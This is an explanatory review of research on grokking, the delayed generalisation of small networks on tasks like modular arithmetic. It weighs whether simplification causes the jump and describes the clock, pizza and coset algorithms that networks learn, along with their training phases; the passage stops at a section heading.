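# Does Grokking Happen Because Networks Become Simpler? Competing Accounts of the Shift from Memorisation to Generalisation

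## Grokking and the claim that it is simplification

Grokking is a delayed jump in test accuracy that some neural networks make long after they have fitted their training data. Early in training, such a network learns to answer every training example correctly but does little better than guessing on unseen examples. After thousands more steps on the same data with no visible change, its accuracy on unseen examples climbs, often to 100%. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely. Many researchers think that the network generalises because it becomes simpler during the delay. Others agree that it becomes simpler at some point but doubt that this causes the jump.

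### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known run used division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, where counting wraps round to 0 after 96. So 90 + 10 gives 3, and 1 divided by 2 gives 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which wraps round to 1. Excluding division by zero, the full table has 9,312 equations. They picked half of these at random as the training set and withheld the other half as the test set. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information that 5 comes after 4, so it could learn about a symbol only from the equations that contain it.

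The network was a tiny version of the transformer, the design behind current language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input symbols). Training accuracy came close to 100% within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

The wait depends heavily on how much of the table is used for training. With a generous share, training and test accuracy rise more or less together. Near the smallest workable share, the wait grows very fast. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, each further 1% cut in training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set did not grow. On some tables, the networks never generalised within the allotted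 steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised their training equations, even with 95% of the table. When Power and colleagues gave as many as 3,000 training equations the wrong answers, the networks still reached 100% training accuracy. A network with that much spare capacity can store the table, so it is odd that it ever learns a rule.

### What moves a network that already fits its data

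For each possible answer a network produces a raw score, the logit, and the answer with the highest logit wins. The margin is the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one. Accuracy registers only whether the margin is positive. Training works on a smoother quantity, the loss, and at each step the optimiser nudges the parameters, or weights, in a direction that should lower the average loss on the training set. With the usual cross-entropy loss, one example contributes

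log(1 + Σ exp(−gap)),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers and each gap is the correct logit minus that wrong answer's logit.

Suppose a task has 97 possible answers and every wrong logit lies 10 below the correct one. Accuracy is perfect and the loss is about 0.004. If the gaps widen to 20, accuracy stays the same but the loss drops to about 0.0000002. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, there is constant pressure towards larger logits, which a network usually produces by enlarging its weights.

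Weight decay works in the opposite direction, shrinking every parameter a little at each training step. Varma and colleagues write it as a penalty of (α/2)‖θ‖² added to the cross-entropy loss, where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters) and α sets the strength of the decay. As the loss approaches zero, its effect on the parameters fades, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. A network can therefore go on changing for a very long time with no effect on its training accuracy.

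None of this yet explains why the change should lead towards a rule. Many settings of the parameters fit the training data perfectly, and together they make up the zero-loss manifold. A circuit is a part of the network's internal computation that carries inputs to outputs in an identifiable way. At some of these settings the network relies on a memorising circuit, which answers the training examples correctly but fails on unseen ones. At others it relies on a generalising circuit, which implements a rule valid for all inputs. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) ask what drives generalisation if the training loss is already near zero.

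One possible explanation is that the network drifts at random among the settings that fit the training data until, by luck, it finds one that generalises. Bertolotti and Cazzola counter this idea with experiments by Barak and colleagues, who trained small networks to compute whether a few chosen bits in a string add up to an odd number. If success depended on luck, running several copies in parallel would have brought it sooner, but it did not. A hidden measure of progress also improved throughout the apparent standstill, so something gives the drift a direction.

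Weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, is an obvious candidate for the cause of grokking, but the evidence suggests it isn't always necessary. On the permutation table, Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the amount of training data needed, compared with most of the other training variants they tried. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, saw no grokking in their small transformers without regularisation, the general name for weight decay and similar penalties. But in the first published example of grokking, the run with the million-step delay, Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off to show how late generalisation can begin.

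Power and colleagues guessed that noise in training drives the network to "flatter/simpler solutions". A solution is flat if small changes to the weights raise its loss only slightly. They trained many networks on the permutation table, stopped when about half of them had generalised, and found a correlation of about −0.8 between sharpness (the opposite of flatness) and test accuracy. This correlation is suggestive, but they measured it at only one point in training, so flatness may be either a cause or a result of generalisation.

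### What "simpler" has meant

Bertolotti and Cazzola state the simplicity idea in general terms: under some measure of complexity, the more complex of two networks that fit the training data has the higher test loss. Their statement doesn't specify the measure, and researchers have used quite different ones.

The simplification claim was first made about the size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argued in *Omnigrok* that solutions which generalise lie at a moderate weight norm, and that grokking is delayed because a network that starts with larger weights takes time to reach that norm. Varma and colleagues argued that a generalising circuit is slower to learn but wins because it is more efficient, producing larger logits for the same norm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the internal workings of networks, still presents this competition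 between circuits as an explanation of grokking.

Simplicity can also mean fewer working parts. Nanda and colleagues found a network that added numbers modulo 113 using waves of only 5 of the 56 available frequencies. In their account, this mechanism builds up gradually before the jump, and weight decay then removes the memorising parts. Merrill and colleagues, whose work Bertolotti and Cazzola summarise, describe a sparse sub-network that takes over from a dense one.

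Rank is a more geometrical notion. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) measure effective rank. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares pᵢ, then compute exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. Two in the ratio 9 to 1 give about 1.4, since most of the stretching is along one direction. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that the network memorises first, and that weight decay then pushes it towards generalisation by lowering rank.

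The last meaning of "simpler" is having a shorter description. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) explains grokking through a rise and fall in the network's complexity. It measures complexity by how far the weights can be compressed once small details are dropped, and argues that the weight norm is an inadequate substitute for this measure. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) also attributes grokking to compression but measures it with a "linear mapping number", roughly a count of the different linear functions the network applies across its inputs.

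These quantities can disagree, and a simple case shows how. Take a two-layer network without bias terms, built from ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero), and double every weight. The weight norm doubles. Effective rank stays the same, because it depends only on shares, and so does the number of frequencies in use. The logits become four times as large, since each layer contributes a factor of two, but they keep their order and so every answer stays the same. Judged by its norm, the network is now twice as complex, and judged by its rank it has not changed. (Efficiency, for the same reason, makes sense only as a comparison between circuits at equal norm.)

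Measures of simplicity also disagree outside contrived cases. In three runs that Mehendale and Chopra continued long after the network had generalised, the norm of its first weight matrix grew on average from 726 to 1,040, while the effective rank of that matrix fell from 115 to 105. The network became simpler by one measure and more complex by the other, so saying that a grokking network "got simpler" means little without naming the measure.

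In some rival accounts, simplification does not cause grokking. Kumar and colleagues hold that the network at first fits the data with internal features that barely differ from their random starting point (lazy training), and that the delay lasts until those features begin to change substantially (rich training). In another proposal, covered in Bertolotti and Cazzola's survey, the logits grow so large that rounding in the computer's arithmetic wipes out the training signal, and learning stalls. Levi and colleagues, working with simple linear models, find that training loss and test loss merely converge at different speeds. Bertolotti and Cazzola regard the mechanisms in their survey as compatible, with each perhaps operating at a different stage of training. That is reasonable, but it does not settle what simplification contributes.

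### Cause, common effect or aftermath

For any given measure of complexity there are three possibilities, and they lead to different expectations.

1. *Simplification drives generalisation.* The measure should begin to fall before test accuracy rises. Forcing it down early should shorten the delay, and holding it up should lengthen the delay or prevent grokking.

2. *Both follow from a common cause.* Weight decay, for instance, might strengthen the generalising circuit and lower the weight norm at the same time. In ordinary runs the two changes would then go together, in either order. Changing the norm by some other route should leave the timing of generalisation alone, while changing the weight decay should shift both.

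3. *Simplification comes afterwards.* The fall should trail the jump in test accuracy, however late the jump comes. Networks that memorise and never generalise should show little of it, and imposing simplicity in advance should bring no benefit.

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers define grokking onset as the first training step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold, often 95%, and check whether their complexity measure changed before or after it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that a collapse in the entropy of the network's internal representations precedes generalisation, but Khanh (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, finds that the effective rank of the embeddings keeps falling for tens of thousands of steps after onset. Both could be right, since they measure different things. Khanh also cites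 work by Sivasankar in which a measure of wave structure settles about 1,700 steps before onset.

Mehendale and Chopra also note that rank usually falls after the network has memorised its data and after test accuracy has risen, so in a single run the fall could be a response to either. To separate these possibilities, they compared runs that all memorised within 250 steps but grokked anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. If rank falls later in the runs that grok later, memorisation is unlikely to explain the fall. But even a change that reliably comes before grokking may be an early symptom of something else, so evidence about timing can weaken the first claim more than it can support it.

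Interventions provide stronger evidence. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026) rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. Over the range used for their main result, the network grokked at every norm, but later at higher ones. The norm therefore causally affects the length of the delay. But a falling norm cannot have been necessary for these networks to generalise, since their norm was held constant. Much of the disagreement over weight norm comes from treating what sets the delay and what produces generalisation as one question, when the two can have different answers.

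However, an intervention's effect depends on its strength, and it can have side effects. In *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), a penalty that confined the network's internal representations to fewer dimensions brought generalisation forward by a factor of up to 52 in some settings, while stronger versions delayed or suppressed it. Mehendale and Chopra warn that the standard way to cap a matrix's rank, writing it as a product of two thinner matrices, changes the speed of training even when it imposes no cap. An experimenter who compares the capped network with an ordinary one may therefore attribute an effect of the product form to low rank. The fair comparison is with a network whose matrix has the same product form but full rank.

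Counterexamples test whether a given kind of simplification is necessary. Khanh and colleagues discuss one from Golechha, who observed grokking on image and text data without weight decay and with a growing norm. Grokking therefore does not always require a falling norm, though a falling norm may still be what matters in modular arithmetic with strong weight decay. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neurons. An explanation based on competing circuits does not obviously extend to those models. Miller and colleagues favour a looser explanation that does, in which complexity and error together guide the search for a solution, but it is much harder to refute. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) cautions that the delay can have different causes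 even when the learning curves look similar, so a result from linear regression may have no bearing on why a transformer groks division modulo 97.

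## The algorithm a grokked network uses for modular addition

Researchers know in unusual detail how a grokked network does modular addition, which helps in judging whether it became simpler. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and generalised after about 10,000 passes through that training set. They found that it turns the two numbers into angles, adds the angles, and turns the result back into a number. Later work has confirmed the use of angles, but it has revised the explanation of how networks add them and has begun to explain where the frequencies that set the angles come from.

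### Adding numbers as angles

If the numbers from 0 to P − 1 are spaced evenly round a circle, like the hours on a clock, each number has an angle, and adding two numbers modulo P amounts to adding their angles. The numbers can also go round in other orders. At frequency k, each number sits k places on from the one before, so the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. Frequencies k and P − k put the numbers in the same order but in opposite directions, so modulus 113 has only 56 distinct frequencies.

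The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, the coordinates of a point on the circle. It then works in four steps.

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for each of a few key frequencies.
2. The middle layers multiply these values together and combine the products according to two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
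   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
   Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, the network can keep them as weights, and this step needs only scaling and adding.
4. The network sums these cosines over the key frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b modulo P, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

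Step 2 is the hard one because a weight matrix can scale its inputs and add them up, but cannot multiply one input by another. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between input positions, can do this because it scales what it moves by a factor that depends on the inputs. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two of the four attention heads formed products this way, each at a single frequency. The other two mostly amplified the embeddings, perhaps because weight decay had kept them small. The network had five key frequencies, so the products for the other three presumably came from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 512 ReLU units that follows the attention.

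Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step round the circle is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 becomes the point (−0.901, 0.434) and 6 becomes (0.623, −0.782). Step 2 gives

cos: (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22
sin: (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is where the number 2 sits on the circle. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62.

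### What extra frequencies buy

With modulus 7 there are only three distinct frequencies. The table shows the score of each possible answer to 3 + 6 at each frequency, and the answer's total when a network adds its scores.

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | 1 and 2 together | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
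| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough for perfect accuracy because the right answer scores highest, but its margin over the nearest wrong answers is only 0.38. The margin grows to 1.60 with two frequencies and 3.50 with all three, because only the right answer scores well at every frequency. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so the nearest wrong answers change: 1 and 3 at frequency 1, 5 and 6 at frequency 2, and 0 and 4 at frequency 3.

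Three waves can separate the right answer from the wrong ones by the same amount as a single wave with less total size, so their advantage doesn't come only from there being more of them. If the network must put every wrong answer at least 10 below the right one, a single wave has to be about 27 times as large as in the table, while three waves have to be about 2.9 times as large each, or 8.6 in total. How much weight norm this saves depends on the architecture, because several layers together determine the size of a wave.

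He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, compared different numbers of frequencies more fairly, using two-layer networks whose weights they set by hand. All the networks added modulo 23 and had 128 hidden units and the same scale. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven.

At modulus 113, a single frequency would be close to useless in practice. The nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, and the wave would have to be nearly 6,500 times as large to widen that gap to 10. Nanda and colleagues show how their network avoids this by adding waves of several frequencies. At frequency 14, answers eight places from the right one score 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full turn of 113. At frequency 35 the same answers score −0.990, so adding the two waves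 puts them well below the right answer. Some answers 16 places away still score well at both frequencies, and a third frequency lowers their scores. The sparsest solution that gets every answer right is therefore not clearly the best, at least for a network whose training rewards a wider gap between right and wrong answers.

### How good the evidence is

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding weights. The embedding had noticeable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later layers made substantial use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They also examined the matrix that converts the activity of the 512 MLP units into 113 logits. The sines and cosines of those five frequencies reproduced it almost exactly, with a remainder below 0.55% of its norm. The logits therefore effectively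 depend on ten directions of MLP activity, two for each frequency.

The activity along those ten directions closely followed cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), as step 2 requires, and these functions explained 93–98% of its variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines from step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

They also deleted parts of the computation (ablation) to test whether the network relies on the pattern, which a close fit does not prove. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies reduced the test loss by 70%, so the deleted part was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing (4.73 for 113 equally likely answers). These two kinds of deletion are the basis of restricted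 and excluded loss, which they later used to track the circuit through training.

Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies, though the frequencies differed between networks. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of the table used for training. Every network that trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm, with two to five key frequencies. In one network, which had trained on 80% of the table and had two key frequencies, the cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the logits, so that network was also doing something else. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, used five to nine frequencies.

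### Clock and pizza

The evidence is weakest for the middle of the computation, where the network combines the two angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that networks can do this in more than one way. They called the algorithm described so far the clock. They then trained a transformer on addition modulo 59 with its attention fixed, so that it gave constant weight to both inputs and could not multiply them. The network still learned the task, and its embeddings still formed circles.

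Instead of multiplying, this network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The midpoint has the coordinates

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)),

so its direction depends on the sum of the inputs and its distance from the centre on their difference. Go back to modulus 7 and frequency 1, and take four pairs whose sum is 2: 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6. All four midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre, the first two on one side and the other two on the opposite side. Every answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. The network has to find the right line while ignoring which side the midpoint is on. For that it needs something like an absolute value, which a pair of ReLU units can compute easily.

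The logits of this pizza algorithm are those of the clock multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The factor shrinks towards zero when the two inputs sit nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint then lies close to the centre, where all the slices meet. For 3 and 6, the factor at frequency 1 is 0.22, so the right answer scores 0.22 and its neighbours 0.14. The factors for the same pair are 0.90 at frequency 2 and 0.62 at frequency 3, and the three frequencies together give the right answer 1.75, against 0.22 for the next-highest answers. Using several frequencies therefore helps a pizza network in a second way. When Zhong and colleagues cut their network down to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

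They used several tests to tell the algorithms apart. For each isolated circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. A fairly good fit to the clock formula therefore doesn't prove that a network uses the clock algorithm. They also tested whether the correct answer's logit varies with the difference between the inputs, as it should in the pizza algorithm. On their scale, where 0 means that the difference accounts for all the variation and 1 means that it accounts for none, the fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and an ordinary transformer scored 0.85.

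Small changes in the network's width or attention strength were enough to switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others learned solutions without circles. Zhong and colleagues found that networks built much like the one Nanda and colleagues studied often learned the pizza algorithm. The 2023 account of the clock algorithm still holds for the network it came from, but not for every network that groks modular addition.

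### From numbers to permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, roughly a set of operations that can be combined and can each be undone. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another group, in which the order of the operations matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a generalisation of the clock that would work for any finite group. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element of the group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation.

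In this algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for c. If c is the right answer, the matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix. The logit is the trace of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest for the identity. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with a separate representation for each frequency, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the clock algorithm's logit.

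Chughtai and colleagues tested the idea on a network that had grokked the permutations of five objects. Two representations, one whose matrices are single numbers and one whose matrices are 4 × 4, explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120, which is the rank those two representations require (1 + 16). Removing the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the activity of the hidden units raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. The researchers found similar patterns in seven groups, including modular addition, but which representations a network used, and how many, varied with its random starting weights.

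This claim has held up less well than the original one about modular addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. Those networks sorted the permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks defined by a smaller group within the larger one. Matrices that fit the logits well may therefore describe what a network computes without describing how, just as the clock formula partly fits networks that use the pizza algorithm.

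### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues think that the variety is mostly superficial. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a large modular problem can be split into smaller ones. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number belongs to both cosets.

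A prime modulus such as 113 does not break up like this. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at some frequency. In the table for modulus 7, frequency 1 narrows the answer to 1, 2 or 3, frequency 2 to 2, 5 or 6, and frequency 3 to 0, 2 or 4. Only 2 is on all three lists. In their account, clocks and pizzas both narrow down the answer in this way.

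The theory also predicts that if a network picks its frequencies at random, the number it needs for a decent margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By the theory's formula, four random frequencies at modulus 113 have at least an even chance of keeping every wrong answer more than 0.4 below the right one. A modulus nine times as large needs six. These numbers are close to the handful of frequencies that Nanda and colleagues observed, and McCracken and colleagues found logarithmic growth in clocks, pizzas and ordinary MLPs over a wide range of moduli. They also replaced the units of many trained networks, up to four layers deep, with fitted waves, and accuracy did not fall across much of the range of settings they tried.

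Their algorithm, however, is a loose template. In it, units respond to numbers that are neighbours at some frequency, but it doesn't specify how a network gets from two inputs to their sum, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. So the networks can share an algorithm at one level of description and differ at a more detailed one. The template also covers only part of what happens in deeper transformers, where McCracken and colleagues needed more complicated waves to fit the units after the first layer.

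McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and fixed input codes use every available frequency, but adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a few. They can produce this change at will, but say they do not yet know why it happens.

### How a network comes by its frequencies

He and colleagues studied the kind of network that uses every frequency. Theirs had two layers and 512 hidden ReLU units, and they trained it on the full table for addition modulo 23, with no test set. By the end of training, the weights into and out of each unit formed clean waves of a single frequency. The frequency varied between units, and together the units covered all eleven.

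The weights start out random, so at first every unit contains a weak mixture of all the frequencies. For each frequency, let α be the size of the wave in the unit's input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D measure how far the two waves are from their ideal alignment, in which the phase of the output wave is twice that of the input wave. For units that square their input, He and colleagues show that early in training

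dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

where p is the modulus. A well-aligned frequency, with D near zero, grows faster. Growth makes it larger, larger waves grow faster still, and alignment improves as training goes on. The frequencies within a unit barely affect one another at this stage, but the leader pulls away exponentially. If all of them start at the same size, the one with the best initial alignment wins. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery, with the tickets drawn when the weights are first set.

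Their proof covers only the start of training, for networks with very small initial weights and squaring units. In their experiments, networks of ReLU units behaved much the same, apart from faint traces at multiples of the winning frequency. When they withheld a quarter of the addition table from training so that the network would grok, frequencies competed in a similar way during memorisation. This left noisy waves, and weight decay then removed the noise.

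They also worked out what the complete set of units computes. Each unit gives a distorted score, but if the phases are spread evenly, the distortions largely cancel, as errors do in a majority vote. In the ideal case, and up to a common scale, every answer starts at −1, the right answer gains p/2, and an answer that is double one of the inputs gains p/4. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer scores 2.5, the doubles of the inputs, 6 and 5 (since 2 × 6 = 12), score 0.75, and everything else scores −1. The two false peaks come from the same factor that causes problems for the pizza algorithm when its inputs sit opposite each other, so even a full set of frequencies does not remove that weakness entirely.

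In another experiment, they replaced the network's ReLU with other functions after training. The network still got every answer right with an absolute value or a square, but with a linear function or a cube its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance level for 23 answers. This supports Zhong and colleagues' view that addition on a circle can use an operation like the absolute value instead of true multiplication.

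### In what sense the solution is simple

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied uses few waves but many MLP units. A formula with a single frequency described each of 433 of the 512 units well, so most of the units took part in the algorithm, and a count of active units would not have suggested a sparse solution.

They also tried replacing weight decay with an ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of each weight. An ℓ1 penalty tends to bring many weights to exactly zero, which weight decay rarely does. None of the networks trained this way grokked. They suspect that the algorithm has to spread over many units, so pressure towards few active units works against it. They tried only three penalty strengths, so the failure may be due to tuning, but it is some evidence against the idea that any pressure towards simplicity will bring on generalisation.

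A network's weights can also contain structure it hardly uses. In the pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found three further circles in the embedding that gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. They conjecture that these circles formed early to handle pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the main circles, and that weight decay later cut them off from the output. A complexity measure applied to the embedding would still count them as part of the solution.

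If the simplest solution is the one with the fewest frequencies, networks seldom learn it. McCracken and colleagues saw single-frequency solutions only rarely, at the edge of the settings they searched. Morwani and colleagues proved that, for one-hidden-layer networks, the largest margin for a given size of weights requires every frequency. The proof uses an unusual measure of weight size, so it does not carry over directly to ordinary weight decay, as He and colleagues note. Still, having few frequencies and needing little weight for a given margin are different kinds of simplicity.

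Chughtai and colleagues tested whether networks learn some representations more often than others by training 50 networks on the permutations of five objects. They expected the networks to learn the representations with the smallest matrices. The results loosely followed that pattern, but many networks learned larger matrices than they needed. Networks also learned one representation with 4 × 4 matrices more often than another of the same size, although the second performs better at equal weight norm. If weight decay simply selected the most efficient circuit available, networks should have learned the second more often.

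## Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies their network ended up using, then measured how much it relied on them at each point in training. They concluded that the network builds its addition algorithm gradually, long before test accuracy jumps, and that the jump comes when weight decay removes what the network had memorised. They measured the gradual build-up directly but inferred that weight decay causes the jump, and experiments with deliberately wrong training labels suggest that this inference is too strong.

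### Restricted and excluded loss

Both of their measures start from the same calculation.

1. Run the network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers and record its logits. Each possible answer then has a 113 × 113 grid of scores, one for every pair.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to each grid, along both its rows and its columns.
3. Set some of the resulting waves to zero.
4. Turn the rest back into logits and compute the loss.

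Restricted loss measures how well the network would do on unseen pairs with only its addition algorithm. It is computed by keeping a constant and 20 waves (the four products of sines and cosines at each key frequency) and setting everything else to zero. Excluded loss measures how well the network could answer its training examples without the algorithm. It is computed on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies.

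A network that has only memorised should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss, and a network that relies entirely on the algorithm should have the opposite. This assumes that memorised answers are spread thinly over all the frequencies, so that deleting five frequencies does little damage to those answers. Neel Nanda, the lead researcher, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that this is not entirely obvious, though probably fine in practice.

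Another weakness of restricted loss is that memorised training answers can affect the scores on unseen pairs. The Fourier transform in step 2 covers both kinds of pair, and a wave in a + b averages over all 113 pairs with the same sum, about 34 of which are training pairs. If a network had only memorised, with the right answer scoring 10 above the others on every training pair and all answers scoring equally on the rest, the restriction would leave the right answer about 0.27 above average even on unseen pairs. That might be enough for high accuracy, but the loss would be about 4.5, barely better than the 4.73 that comes from guessing. So a large fall in restricted loss is good evidence of a working algorithm, and stronger evidence than high accuracy under the same restriction.

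### The three phases

Each training step used the whole training set, so one step was also one epoch (a full pass through the data). Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Test loss | High | High and flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
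| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Weight norm | Rises | Falls smoothly | Falls sharply |

At the end of memorisation, the network does worse than guessing on unseen pairs. Nanda said on AXRP that a network has to learn to spread probability evenly over the 113 possible answers, and that training doesn't push it to learn this if it already gets every training example right. It therefore gives confident wrong answers. For the next 8,000 epochs the ordinary loss curves barely change, while the other measures change steadily. The weights become concentrated on a few frequencies, slowly at first and then quickly during cleanup.

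Four more networks with different starting weights went through the same phases. All finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Other training settings can shorten the whole process. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), a transformer learning the same task reached nearly perfect training accuracy by about step 800 and perfect test accuracy by step 1,939.

Nanda and colleagues claim that the generalising circuit is already in place when cleanup begins, and that the jump in test performance happens during cleanup. On AXRP, Nanda said that cleanup uncovered the right solution, which had been there all along. Until then, he said, the memorised part added too much noise on unseen pairs for a fairly good circuit to overcome.

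The measurements are good evidence that the circuit grows gradually, but they don't separate growth from removal as clearly as the phase names suggest. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the circuit is still improving while test loss drops. Nanda acknowledged this in the same interview, calling the distinction "not perfectly pure". Removal also seems to start early. Excluded loss measures how well the network does on its training examples without the key frequencies, and it rises throughout circuit formation, so the memorised part must already be getting weaker. Varma and colleagues likewise describe training as strengthening one circuit and weakening the other at the same time.

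### A few units outgrow the rest

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar changeover in a task with no circular structure. Each input was a string of 40 entries, each either +1 or −1, and the right answer was the product of the entries at three fixed positions. The network had to learn which three positions mattered from 1,000 training strings. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, and they trained it five times with weight decay.

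In one study, researchers isolated the part of the network that produced its predictions by deleting the units with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. The number of units left after this pruning fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. By the end of training, six units were enough in three runs and eight in the other two.

They then traced these few units back through training. Their average norm was about the same as that of the other units until shortly before the jump, when it began to grow rapidly while the norm of the rest slowly shrank. At the jump, the small group on its own began to reproduce the full network's predictions on test data. The growth may explain why the network became sparser, since a few very large units can outweigh hundreds of small ones that are still there. Merrill and colleagues think the growth probably caused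 the changeover, but their evidence is the timing.

They also showed that the networks did not find the sparsest solution. Four units are enough to multiply three such entries, but all five runs ended with at least six.

Their paper also gives reason to doubt that the early network only memorises. They trained a two-layer transformer on tables like those of Power and colleagues. Before grokking, the network got almost no unseen division examples right, but its accuracy on unseen sums was above chance. That accuracy matched the share of unseen sums that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result. The network had apparently already learned that a + b equals b + a, so the solution that grokking replaces can include a partial rule.

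### Learning the rule and the exceptions

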